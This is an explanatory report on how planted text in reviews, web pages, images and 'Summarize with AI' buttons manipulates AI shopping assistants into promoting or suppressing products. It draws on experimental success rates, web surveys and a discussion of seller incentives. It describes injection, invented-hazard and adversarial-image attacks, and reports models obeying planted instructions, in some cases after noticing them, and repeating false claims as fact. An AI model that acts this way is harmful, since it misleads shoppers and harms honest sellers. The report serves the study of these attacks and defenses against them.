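*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of sabotage in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products copied from real listings. Each task describes a product, and the agent has to find and buy it. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. Then, in one review of the product the agent was supposed to buy, they added a false legal warning and an instruction to leave the page.

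The test included only products that the agent normally chose in at least three of five runs. An attack counted as successful if the agent opened the product's page and then picked something else, again in three of five runs. An agent running on GPT-4o abandoned 31.7% of these products.

The researchers' defense cut that figure to zero by splitting the agent in two. One model reads each review and returns only two whole numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. A second model, which does the buying, receives the median of each number and the count of reviews but never the text, so an instruction planted in a review can't reach it. The defended agent completed 22.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 21.8% without the defense, so withholding the review text doesn't seem to have hurt its performance. This is weak evidence, though, because the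 reviews were artificial and both agents failed most tasks.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the defense doesn't stop lies. If five honest reviews of camera B score 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10 for support, and a competitor adds a false report of a battery fire that scores 0, the median falls only from 9 to 8.5. But if B is new and has a single honest review scoring 9, the same lie cuts the median to 4.5. The defense also reduces a true report of a battery fire to one low score, which may barely change the median.

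A planted review can also make an agent cancel an order. Wang and colleagues tested one written for this purpose. With GPT-5, it succeeded in 55.56% of runs when its star rating matched its hostile tone, but in only 19.44% when the rating was favorable. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, it succeeded in 86.11% of runs with either rating. Checking whether a review's text matches its rating gives little lasting protection, because a saboteur chooses both the text and the rating.

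### Invented dangers

A hostile review can sabotage a rival without giving the model any instructions. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend providers of ten travel services, such as taxis and surf lessons. The models read a page of reviews and listings, and a quarter of the reviews were fake. Each fake review described an invented hazard at a legitimate provider and recommended LocalGems, a company that doesn't exist.

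In a comparison on four models, reviews that accused the other providers of endangering customers made LocalGems the main or only recommendation in 60.4% of answers, nearly as often as planted instructions did (66.0%). When the reviews accused those providers of unethical conduct instead, the rate was only 8.2%, about the same as with simple praise for LocalGems. The models evidently treat a reported danger as a reason to exclude a provider, which is sensible if the report is true.

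The researchers also counted how often the model ruled out a legitimate provider. They then added a rule to the model's instructions, requiring independent support before it rejects a provider on safety grounds:

| Model | Chose LocalGems | Ruled out a legitimate provider | Chose LocalGems, with the rule | Ruled out a legitimate provider, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% | 83.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
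| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 90.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 11.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 ruled out a legitimate provider in nine answers out of ten, although it looks fairly resistant if one counts only the attacker's gains. In at least 37% of its answers, a competitor lost and LocalGems gained nothing. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model did the counting, and it agreed only moderately with a person who checked how the choice was made in 100 of the answers.

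The attack also worked on commercial browser assistants reading a live test page. Microsoft Edge's Copilot and Brave's assistant recommended the attacker's listing in all 20 trials, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. On a page of 120 reviews, four fake reviews succeeded 74% of the time, nearly as often as 32 fakes (78%). When the system first had to find the page among others, success ranged from 1% to 57%, depending mostly on the retrieval method.

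The rule requiring independent support takes little effort to apply and is very effective here, but the attackers did not try to get around it. They could do so by describing the same hazard from several accounts in different words. The rule would also hold back a real customer's first report of faulty brakes until someone else confirmed it, much as the standing check would hold back an honest competitor's warning.

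### Altered product images

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, sabotaged a product by changing its picture. They showed six commercial models photos of a $280 Samsung watch and a $400 Apple Watch, and every model recommended the Apple Watch. They then altered the Apple photo so that a model would perceive a toy watch made of candy. On a scale of 0 to 255, no color value in the photo changed by more than 4, so a person still sees an Apple Watch. Most of the models switched to the Samsung. (A caption in the paper says all of them did.)

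Software makes such a photo by adjusting its pixels until several public image-recognition models represent it almost the same way as the candy watch. The attacker has no access to the internals of the commercial models, but the altered photo often works on them too. Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't help, because the photo contains no instructions and the model's answer matches what it detects in the image.

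This test used one pair of products, and the models received only pictures. A real shop page would also give the watch's name and price in text, which might correct the mistake. Pictures with prominent writing were harder to disguise and needed much larger changes. In a separate test with celebrities' faces, changes as small as those to the Apple Watch almost never produced the intended misidentification.

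The saboteur also has to get the altered photo onto the rival's listing. Camera B's maker normally uploads its own photos, though a reseller who shares the listing might be able to replace one. A competitor could more easily post a doctored photo in a customer review. The researchers tested neither route, so their experiment shows that models are vulnerable to altered photos but gives little evidence about whether an outsider could exploit this in a shop.

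### When an instruction to recommend a product backfires

Text that favors a rival can also sabotage it. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the best two products. Four of the documents covered the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a well-specified product from a little-known brand. Paeng edited one of the four, a blog review, to include an instruction to recommend the Edifier, and left the other three unchanged.

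Other versions of the review used persuasion, such as an emotional story and an unfounded claim to be number one. A combined version had the instruction, the persuasive text, a sensational opening and three times the original length. For two models, Paeng also replaced the review with one of a Sennheiser product. These are the shares of runs in which the Edifier made the top two:

| Model | Original review | Instruction only | Persuasion only | Combined | Review removed |
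|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% | 67% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% | 48% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% | 2% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% | 0% | 28% |

The instruction made GPT-4o-mini favor the Edifier, as a cheating seller would hope, but Claude Opus 4.6 nearly stopped recommending it. With the combined version, Opus left the Edifier out of the top two in all 50 runs. It never refused to answer and recommended other brands instead.

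Opus favored the Edifier more often when the review was missing than when it contained the instruction. Paeng bases this conclusion on the fall from 28% to 0%, but the combined version changed several things at once. It is cleaner to compare the 28% with the 8% for the instruction alone, or 14 runs against 4. A gap that wide would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. On Sonnet 4.6, both figures are 8%, so the instruction may only have canceled the benefit of one good review there.

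Opus did not become suspicious of everything it read. When Paeng put the instruction in a document about Apple's earbuds instead, the Edifier's rate fell only from 54% to 46%, which could easily be chance. Paeng suggests that the model lowers its trust in the whole brand, but concedes that a cruder reaction to certain words would produce the same results.

Asking the model to be fair did not help. In one test, Opus had to check every document for planted instructions before choosing. It found the instruction in all 50 runs and in 96% of them wrote that it would judge the product on its merits, but it recommended the Edifier in only 4%. When Opus reasoned step by step about the original documents, it recommended the Edifier in 72% of runs. The most effective remedy was telling the model to decide on battery life, price and other specifications, which raised the rate to 36% on Opus and 22%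 on Sonnet.

### From backfire to sabotage

Paeng points out that a competitor might exploit this reaction deliberately. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a page about a brand contains an instruction to recommend that brand, the model turns against it.
2. An outsider can put such an instruction on a page that the assistant reads.
3. So an outsider can make the assistant stop recommending the brand.

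The evidence for the first step is strong for one model and one product. Even there, 0 of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and all 50 runs used the same question and documents. Sonnet's fall from 13 recommendations to 4 is less certain, especially since Paeng made many comparisons. For other brands, Paeng tested only the combined version. Opus's recommendation rate for Apple's AirPods Pro 3 fell from 76% to 42%, but its drop for Samsung's Galaxy Buds3 Pro, from 34% to 20%, could be chance. Haiku 4.5 recommended all three brands more often.

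The models tested are also getting old. Paeng collected the data between February and May 2026, and Anthropic has since released Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. It is an open question whether newer models penalize a brand this way. The SIREN experiments on Sonnet 5 don't answer it, because most of the businesses promoted there weren't on the list to begin with and so couldn't be dropped from it.

The second step is partly true, since anyone can write a blog post or, on many sites, a review. But Paeng edited an existing favorable review, which an outsider usually can't do. A saboteur would have to add a new page or comment and leave all four original documents intact. The experiment didn't test that case. Paeng also gave the model all 40 documents directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a live assistant would retrieve the planted page.

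A security filter might catch the instruction first. The two commercial detectors that Zendel and colleagues tested flagged 46% and 84% of planted instructions. A filter that deletes only the instruction protects both the brand and the shopper. But if the filter discards the whole page, the brand loses a good review, and that loss alone cut the Edifier's rate on Opus from 54% to 28%.

Even if both steps hold, the saboteur has to know which model the shoppers use. The instruction lowered the Edifier by 46 percentage points on Opus but raised it by 23 on GPT-4o-mini. If those were the only two models, the attack would help the Edifier overall once GPT-4o-mini had more than twice as many users as Opus. A longer version of the review with the instruction helped the Edifier even more on newer GPT models, raising it from 24% to 82% on GPT-5.4.

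A small competitor might gain little anyway, since Apple, Samsung and Sony earbuds took 87 of the 100 places in Opus's answers with the combined version. Inventing a danger seems more practical, because it moved recommendations toward the attacker's listing on all six models that Zendel and colleagues tested. The planted instruction's one advantage for a saboteur is that it makes the victim look guilty.

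### Whether to punish the brand

Bing can demote websites that contain planted instructions or remove them from its results, under a Microsoft rule quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. Microsoft later expanded the rule into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, according to Search Engine Journal.

The rule is aimed at people who add such text to their own pages. That makes sense for a product page that only camera B's maker can edit, but less sense for a customer review on the maker's website. If the text is on an independent blog, the penalty falls on the blogger. A penalty on the brand would apply to B everywhere, including on pages its maker has never seen.

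Platforms have a reason to penalize planted text, because if assistants merely ignore it, a seller can keep trying new wording at almost no risk. But a penalty large enough to deter sellers also gives saboteurs a reason to attach such text to a rival's product.

The penalty also makes planted text weaker evidence that the brand planted it. Suppose that brands themselves wrote 95 of 100 planted promotions and rivals trying to frame them wrote 5. A platform that saw one would be right to suspect the brand. If the platform then starts removing these brands from its recommendations, 80 of the guilty brands might stop and 25 more saboteurs might start. Rivals would then have written 30 of the remaining 45 promotions, so two thirds of the brands that the platform punishes would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the share planted by rivals should rise whenever planting text is easy and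 the platform can't tell who did it.

The most defensible compromise is probably to punish sellers only for text in places they control, such as their own listings and product feeds. In reviews and other places where anyone can post, the platform would delete the planted words, keep the rest, and not penalize the seller. This would remove most of the incentive to frame a competitor, unless the saboteur can break into the seller's account. But it would also give dishonest sellers a reason to move their own planted text to reviews and paid articles, where they could deny having written it.

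## What has been found on the live web, and why sellers would do it

People have planted instructions for AI models on thousands of live web pages, but few of the known examples concern products, and fewer still concern a rival. The most detailed count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and colleagues, 2026), which covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions.

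### A count across 1.2 billion web addresses

Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched about half of its October 2025 edition for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches, because many were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 cases. In the Common Crawl sample, which gives the fairer estimate of how common the practice is, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

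More than half of the instructions seem meant to disrupt whatever system reads the page, for example by making a model produce random numbers. Many others forbid AI companies to reuse the content or try to expose bots. Only 1,521 cases, on 139 hosts, aim to manipulate someone's reputation, and most of these promote something:

| Aim of the instruction | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 35 |
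| Make the model cite the page | 542 | 2 |
| Get a positive review | 502 | 85 |
| Get links to a site | 346 | 10 |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 | 23 |

The rows add up to more than 1,521 because one instruction can have several aims.

Two of the most repeated texts come closer to suppression. One declares its page the authority on its subject and tells the model to trust no other source. The other tells the model to send the user to a different website and stop there. Either could keep competitors out of an answer. But each text appears on only one host, with 541 copies of the first and 1,262 of the second, so at most two site operators are responsible. Khodayari and colleagues withheld the sites' names, so readers can't tell whether either site sells anything.

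The researchers had no category for instructions to leave out competitors. The two texts together account for 1,803 cases, more than the reputation category contains, so the researchers must have classified at least some of the redirects elsewhere. They could likewise have classified an instruction to leave out a rival as a promotion or as a general attempt to override a model's task.

The published example closest to suppression comes from hiring. It is a hidden instruction for the screening system to give one candidate a perfect score and take five points off everyone else's. The instruction doesn't name the other candidates, and it would lower their scores even if the employer had enough jobs for all of them. A seller could use the same method against rival cameras, but none of the published examples does this.

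Site operators placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18% were in material such as job postings and marketplace listings, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other visitor contributions. The survey therefore gives little sign of outsiders sabotaging competitors by posting instructions on their pages. However, it wouldn't detect the invented hazards that worked so well in fake reviews, because those contain no instructions.

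The phrase search can also miss instructions that are worded politely. About 99% of the confirmed cases try to override the model's task, partly because the search looked for override phrases. A camera page that politely asks assistants to discuss only one brand might match none of the 3,963 phrases. The researchers call their total a lower bound and add that the search could miss text in other languages, words inside images, and pages that show instructions only to certain AI agents.

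Planted instructions tend to stay on a page. The researchers looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection in that copy.

### How often models obeyed

To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different ones from their collection and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, making 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

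| Form in which the model received the page | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the instructions most often, at a rate of 8% in plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden, so the model processes it as ordinary writing. The other three forms keep some of that structure. But the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process, and those failures aren't evidence that the models would have ignored the instructions.

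In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

The 1.6% figure is a poor guide to shopping because many of the 100 instructions had nothing to do with the summary the user wanted, and attacks generally work better when they fit the request. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a small test in June 2026 that came closer to a shopper's question. Twelve consumer assistants each read a page that described a pair of earbuds and contained a hidden instruction. One obeyed it and three warned the user. But the question concerned only that page, so the test couldn't show whether an assistant would leave out a competing product.

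### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Companies also get users to deliver the planted text themselves. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found over 50 prompts planted this way by 31 companies in 14 industries. Many of the prompts belonged to "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites.

The button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, as the user expects, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it can influence answers weeks later, when the user asks about something else. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy, including product features, for the assistant to save.

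This differs from indirect prompt injection because the text arrives as the user's own message. Training a model to put the user's request above web page text offers little protection here, because the marketer's words are part of that request. The user clicked the button but agreed only to a summary.

Every company in Microsoft's sample was a real business, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free software package and website plugins. Their makers advertise them as a way to get cited in future AI answers. A small shop could add such a button without understanding how an assistant's memory works.

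All the prompts Microsoft quotes are promotional. Its report includes an invented scenario called "competitor sabotage", in which a freelancer's assistant keeps recommending one invoicing service. Nothing in the story targets another service, so rivals lose only by not being recommended. Microsoft doesn't report how often the real prompts worked. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its own Copilot no longer behaved as earlier reports had described.

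### Surveys by Google and Unit 42

Google ran its own search of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found text written to make assistants promote one business over others, including a long, intricate instruction that appeared to come from automated marketing software. Google doesn't say how many pages contained such text.

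Google also reports that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It applies the word "malicious" to attempts to steal data or destroy files and lists search engine optimization separately, so the increase probably doesn't measure sellers' attempts to promote their own products or suppress rival ones.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined pages that the company's own systems had detected. It classified 8.1% of the cases as "SEO poisoning", a term it uses for promoting malicious sites such as phishing pages, not for ordinary marketing. One example was a site impersonating a betting service, with visible footer text that described it as the only trusted source for players in India.

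A page for a spa in Costa Rica is more relevant to ordinary sellers. Its hidden text contains instructions to write a positive review and leave out negative or balanced judgments, along with claims that the spa is better than its competitors. In Unit 42's description, "suppress" refers to criticism of the spa itself. Still, a model that followed the instructions would give a traveler a one-sided comparison that makes the other spas look worse.

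Unit 42 also found a page aimed at shopping agents. It contained off-screen text instructing an agent to buy a pair of running shoes immediately, as part of a test that the agent would otherwise fail. An agent that obeyed would have no reason to compare other shoes. Unit 42 does not show that any assistant or agent followed the instructions on these pages.

### Pages that name a competitor

None of the examples published in these surveys is a product page that names a competitor and tells an assistant to leave it out. The closest commercial case is in *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a blog post by the web security company Reflectiz. It describes another security vendor whose website has pages comparing its product with competitors' products. Each page has an "Ask AI" button with a prompt that tells the assistant to base its summary only on the vendor's page and to save the vendor as a trusted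 source. The prompt is the same on every page except for the competitor's name.

This instruction keeps out the competitor's own account and any independent review, though the assistant would presumably still discuss the competitor. A buyer who clicks for a second opinion therefore gets the vendor's opinion again. A button on camera A's website could mislead a shopper comparing A with camera B in the same way, and B's recommendation rate might fall without any instruction against B.

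The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that sellers don't suppress named rivals. A survey can find such cases only if the planted text contains the phrases it searches for. Microsoft advises security teams to look for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", but a search for those words would miss a prompt that only tells an assistant to exclude a brand. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling, which could include marketplaces where direct competitors sell. A false claim that a rival product has been discontinued is also hard to detect because it looks like any other sentence on a product page.

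Khodayari and colleagues released the text of all 15,387 injections without the web addresses. Anyone could search these texts for brand names and requests not to mention something. This would show whether the collection already contains instructions to leave out named brands, but not how much the team's phrase search missed.

### Why an attack that usually fails can still pay

Planted text costs almost nothing, and assistants can keep reading it for years. In the 2026 search test by Chen and colleagues, hidden instructions worked in only 0.3% of attempts. If assistants read a camera's page 20,000 times a month and followed the hidden instructions at that rate, the maker would gain 60 recommendations a month. If one in 20 of those led to a sale with a profit of $60, the maker would earn an extra $180 a month.

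All of these numbers except the 0.3% are invented, and that rate came from only two successes, on two of 13 models. If shoppers mostly use the other 11, the text may earn the seller nothing. The seller could also lose far more than $180 if a search engine demotes the page. But a seller who expects no penalty has little reason not to plant the text, even knowing that it nearly always fails.

Sellers may also plant text because they think their competitors are doing it. Whether that is a good reason depends on what happens when several sellers attack the same assistant.

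### Four sellers and a prisoner's dilemma

In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to choose among four competing products, and varied how many of the four product pages contained an attack. The assistants recommended a product more often if its page contained an attack, no matter how many competitors' pages already did. But when all four pages contained one, the assistants recommended each product less often than when none did.

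This is a version of the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the original story, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Nestaas and colleagues plot their recommendation rates without printing the numbers, so the following table uses invented ones with the same pattern:

| Sellers attacking | Rate for each attacker | Rate for each seller who abstains | Sum of the four rates |
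|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.45 | – | 1.80 |

When no seller attacks, each has a rate of 0.80. If one attacks, its rate rises to 0.95 and the other three fall to 0.40. Any one of those three can then raise its rate to 0.75 by attacking too. Sellers have the same incentive at every later step in the table, and the last one to abstain can go from 0.15 to 0.45 by attacking. Once all four attack, each has a rate of 0.45, compared with 0.80 if none had.

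The first attacker gains 0.15, while the others lose 1.20 in total. The losses can exceed the gain because an instruction to mention only one product shortens the list of recommendations, and conflicting instructions can empty it. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

A penalty can change the outcome without making every attack unprofitable. Suppose a rate of 1 is worth $10,000 a month to a seller, and attacking carries an expected penalty of $2,000. The first attacker would gain only $1,500, less than the penalty, so no seller would want to go first. But once one seller attacks, each of the others would gain at least $3,000 by joining. The market could settle with all four abstaining or all four attacking, depending on what each seller expects the others to do. In such a market, a survey that made planted text look normal could encourage more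 of it.

The pattern held in most of the other settings that Nestaas and colleagues tried, including searches in which the invented products competed with real ones, though its severity depended on the model. Plugins failed collectively in a different way. When several single-source news plugins attacked at once, Claude 3 Opus went back to the neutral plugin that gathered news from many sources, or chose none, so the attacks canceled each other out.

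These results come from early 2024, and most of the attacks on the search assistants used instructions. If a newer model ignores an instruction on one page, it will probably ignore instructions on four pages, and sellers would no longer be tempted to plant them. False claims still work on some recent models, so sellers who use them might still face the dilemma. The false-claim experiments described earlier did not test this, because they had only one attacker at a time.

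### When many sellers optimize

C-SEO Bench, a benchmark by Puerto and colleagues, tests competition among sellers who rewrite their pages without attacking anyone. It has more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, including Amazon products, video games and books. The researchers rewrote some documents to add statistics, cite sources or sound more authoritative, and varied the share of sellers using these rewrites.

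Most of these methods did little even for a single seller, so sellers had little reason to start using them. Moving a document closer to the front of the model's input helped much more than rewriting it. A camera maker with a limited budget might therefore do better to improve its place in ordinary search results.

C-SEO Bench supports only part of the claim that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. It shows that the average gain shrinks as more sellers rewrite their text, but it can't show that everyone loses. It measures position in a list, and the average position across all sellers never changes, so their only shared loss would be the money they spent on rewriting. Recommendation rates, however, can all fall together, as they did in the experiment with four attackers.

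Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, measured how an unaltered page fares when competing pages are rewritten. They gave a model five documents per question and scored how much of the answer drew on each one, giving more weight to early sentences. The unaltered page scored 20.03 when no competitor had been rewritten, close to the 20 expected from an equal share. Its average was 17.99 across tests with zero to four rewritten competitors. Without the tests that had no rewritten competitors, the average would be about 17.5.

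Competition didn't reduce the incentive to rewrite. Adding statistics raised the score by 3.05, from 20.03 to 23.08, when competitors left their pages alone. Across all levels of competition, it raised the average score by 3.66, from 17.99 to 21.65. But when all four competitors had rewritten their pages, every method that made only one kind of change scored below 20.03, so a seller using one of these methods would have been better off if nobody had rewritten anything.

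This looks much like the dilemma, but the five pages can't all lose because their scores are close to shares of a fixed total. The competitors used a mixture of methods, some much stronger than adding statistics, and presumably gained what the weaker page lost. The questions were also general rather than focused on shopping. The experiment therefore confirms that a seller can lose by leaving its page unchanged while competitors rewrite theirs, but it doesn't show that honest rewriting hurts sellers as a group.

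Readers may also lose something in this contest. Sourirajan and colleagues built a rewriting method that takes competing pages into account. It scored highest of all, but a language model's rating of how faithful the answers were to the original sources fell from 8.29 to 4.90. The researchers note that this rating can't separate useful additions from invented ones. They had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, but a dishonest seller wouldn't give that instruction.

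### Sellers who gain by doing nothing

The four-seller table assumes that each attack hurts all the attacker's competitors. But when an attack suppresses one named rival, the remaining sellers gain whether or not they took part.

In the invented camera market used earlier, camera B lost 0.8 of a place per answer when someone suppressed it. Camera A gained 0.1 of that, D gained 0.3, and the rest went to C and the minor brands. Suppose again that a rate of 1 is worth $10,000 a month, so A gains $1,000 and D gains $3,000 if B disappears. Planting the text costs $1,500, including the risk of a penalty, and a second attack on B achieves nothing more. These are the monthly results for A and D:

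| | D does nothing | D suppresses B |
|---|---|---|
| **A does nothing** | A: $0, D: $0 | A: +$1,000, D: +$1,500 |
| **A suppresses B** | A: −$500, D: +$3,000 | A: −$500, D: +$1,500 |

Seller A never has a reason to suppress B. Doing so would cost A more than it brings in, and if D does it instead, A gains $1,000 without spending anything. D would also prefer that A do it, but D can expect to profit even if it acts alone. D will therefore probably plant the text, and A, C and the minor brands will benefit without having done anything wrong. An investigator who suspected every seller whose rate rose would mostly be suspecting innocent sellers.

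If the cost rises to $3,500, neither A nor D would act alone, even though together they would gain $4,000. Each would wait for the other, and B would be safe. B's competitors may therefore attack less than would suit them as a group, unlike the sellers in the prisoner's dilemma, who attack more than is good for them.

This may be one reason why promotion is so much more common than named suppression in the surveys. A seller keeps most of what it gains by promoting itself but shares the gains from removing a rival with the other competitors. But the surveys' search phrases could also produce this pattern, so it is weak support for the theory. The sharing problem also doesn't protect B completely. A marketing agency with several of B's competitors as clients could divide the $3,500 among them, and each would then pay less than it expected to gain.

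## Whether a user can notice that an option is missing

If a shopper asks for three cameras and gets three, the answer looks complete. To notice that someone has suppressed another camera, the shopper has to expect it on the list, see that it's missing, and have a reason to suspect interference rather than ordinary selection. Many shoppers won't expect it, because people often ask an assistant when they don't know which products exist.

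Planted text that promotes a product leaves more for a user to notice than text that hides a rival. In Search Engine World's earbuds test, only Mistral's assistant followed the hidden text. It summarized complaints about the battery and then added that the earbuds were the best available. A reader could spot that contradiction without knowing anything about earbuds. If the assistant had instead left out a competing pair, the answer would have read normally.

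### Expecting the right products

Even a shopper who knows the market may expect brands that the models rarely or never recommend. Malthouse and colleagues asked six models to recommend brands without describing a shopper's needs. The answers never included L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer hiking jackets, or Braun or Philips coffee makers. Disney Cruise Line scored well above Viking on a commercial measure of brand prominence, but the models often recommended Viking and almost never Disney.

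In *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant, cafe and bar recommendations, four assistants answered 2,208 requests and recommended only 689 of the 4,776 places in the market. They never recommended 72.6% of the established places with at least 50 Google ratings. A diner whose favorite cafe is missing from an answer therefore has very little reason to suspect an attack.

A shopper can check a list of three products for a missing one in seconds. But when a shopping agent presents a single camera for approval, it has left out every other camera, so the absence of a rival excluded because of planted text doesn't stand out.

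### How much an absence reveals

Suppose camera B appears in 90% of clean answers and 30% of attacked ones, and attacks affect 1% of answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are attacked and B is missing from 70 of them. The other 9,900 are clean and B is missing from 990. A shopper who doesn't see B is therefore looking at one of 1,060 answers, of which 70 involve an attack:

P(attack | B missing) = (0.01 × 0.7) / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7%

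One absence makes an attack much more likely than before, but ordinary selection is still the explanation 93% of the time.

Now suppose the shopper asks three times and never sees B. If the planted text affects either all three answers or none, and the answers are otherwise independent, the calculation becomes:

P(attack | B missing three times) = (0.01 × 0.7³) / (0.01 × 0.7³ + 0.99 × 0.1³) ≈ 78%

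The result depends heavily on how often the assistant recommends the product when nobody interferes. The table keeps the 1% starting chance and changes the product:

| Product | Rate in clean answers | Rate in attacked answers | Chance of attack after one absence | After three independent absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always recommended | 99% | 30% | 41% | Over 99% |
| Camera B | 90% | 30% | 7% | 78% |
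| Edifier earbuds on Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| Little-known camera | 5% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Paeng measured the Edifier rates with and without a planted instruction, and the other rates are invented. The shopper should expect the little-known camera to be missing whether or not there is an attack. Even if an attack removed it from every answer, the shopper would need to see about 90 independent absences in a row before an attack became as likely as not, so makers of little-known products are the least likely to get help from an observant customer.

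Answers to repeated questions are rarely independent, because the assistant may read the same pages, use the same stock data and remember the earlier conversation. Suppose B is out of stock on 8% of days, and the assistant always omits it on those days but omits it about 2% of the time on others. B still appears in about 90% of clean answers. But if the shopper asks three times in one day and never sees B, the chance of an attack is only about 4%, lower than after a single absence. Being out of stock would keep B out of all three answers, whereas an attack that lets B through 30% of the time would usually let it appear at least once.

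Waiting a few days or starting a chat without memory would make the answers more independent. But the assistant might then retrieve different pages and miss the planted text, so B could reappear even though the attack was real.

The 1% starting chance may also be far too high. In the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, about one page in 124,000 contained an injected instruction. If an assistant read ten random pages from that collection, the chance that it would encounter an injected instruction would be about one in 12,400, and three independent absences would raise that chance to only about 3%. Injected instructions could be more common on product pages than on the web as a whole, though.

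### Traces in the answer

A user could still notice an attack if the assistant cited a suspicious page, refused to answer or explained why it had rejected a product. In experiments, these signs have often been missing.

When Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on a separate page, the attack seldom succeeded. In 80% of the successful attacks, Bing didn't mention that page, so a user would have had no link to it.

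A refusal would tell the user that something was wrong, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never refused in 300 of Paeng's runs. The earbuds that replaced Edifier were well known, and a shopper would expect to see them anyway.

Disparagement can leave the user more evidence, because an agent may repeat the false claim as its reason. In the package experiments by Louck and colleagues, labeling each description with its publisher's name stopped none of the 72 attacks. One agent wrote that the attacker's documentation "explicitly states" that the competing package had been retired, and chose the attacker's package for that reason. A programmer who read this could check the claim with the competitor, but someone who received only the package name would have nothing to check.

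Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the successes to 51 of 72. Putting a warning around the false sentence itself left only three. In those three cases, the agent treated the warning as if the registry were cautioning against the honest package. A user who read the agent's explanation would think the accusation came from a neutral party.

### The test of twelve assistants

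Search Engine World's test suggests that an assistant can sometimes alert the user. The testers gave each assistant a link to the page about the earbuds, an invented product, and asked what a buyer should know. The page contained hidden instructions to praise the earbuds and include a verification code, and Mistral's assistant included the code. Only Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user.

Each assistant received its own web address and code, and the server recorded every visit. When Mistral's answer included the code, the testers therefore knew that it had come from the hidden text. Only nine of the twelve assistants had opened the page, according to the server's records, so it is more accurate to say that one in nine obeyed and three in nine gave a warning.

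The sample is very small, with one run each for eleven assistants and two for Perplexity, all using the same question. Even if all nine had the same chance of obeying, one success would fit a true rate from under 1% to nearly 50%. The testers also deliberately made the instruction obvious by addressing it to any AI assistant summarizing the page, so assistants may not give the same warnings about subtler text.

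The question didn't include a rival, so the test provides little evidence about suppression. The testers had also chosen the page, so it was natural for the assistant to comment on it. An assistant that finds a suspicious page while comparing cameras might ignore it without telling the user.

The page also contained a visible but unsupported claim that the battery stopped holding a charge after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four repeated this as fact and four said it was unverified. Either way, the user had a claim to check, which they would not have had if the assistant had rejected the earbuds without mentioning the battery.

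### Omission neglect

People often overlook missing information even when nobody has hidden it. Consumer researchers call this *omission neglect*. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, add that people who notice a gap frequently fill it with their own inferences, which can make them overconfident. A shopper who notices that B is missing might decide that B is a poor camera.

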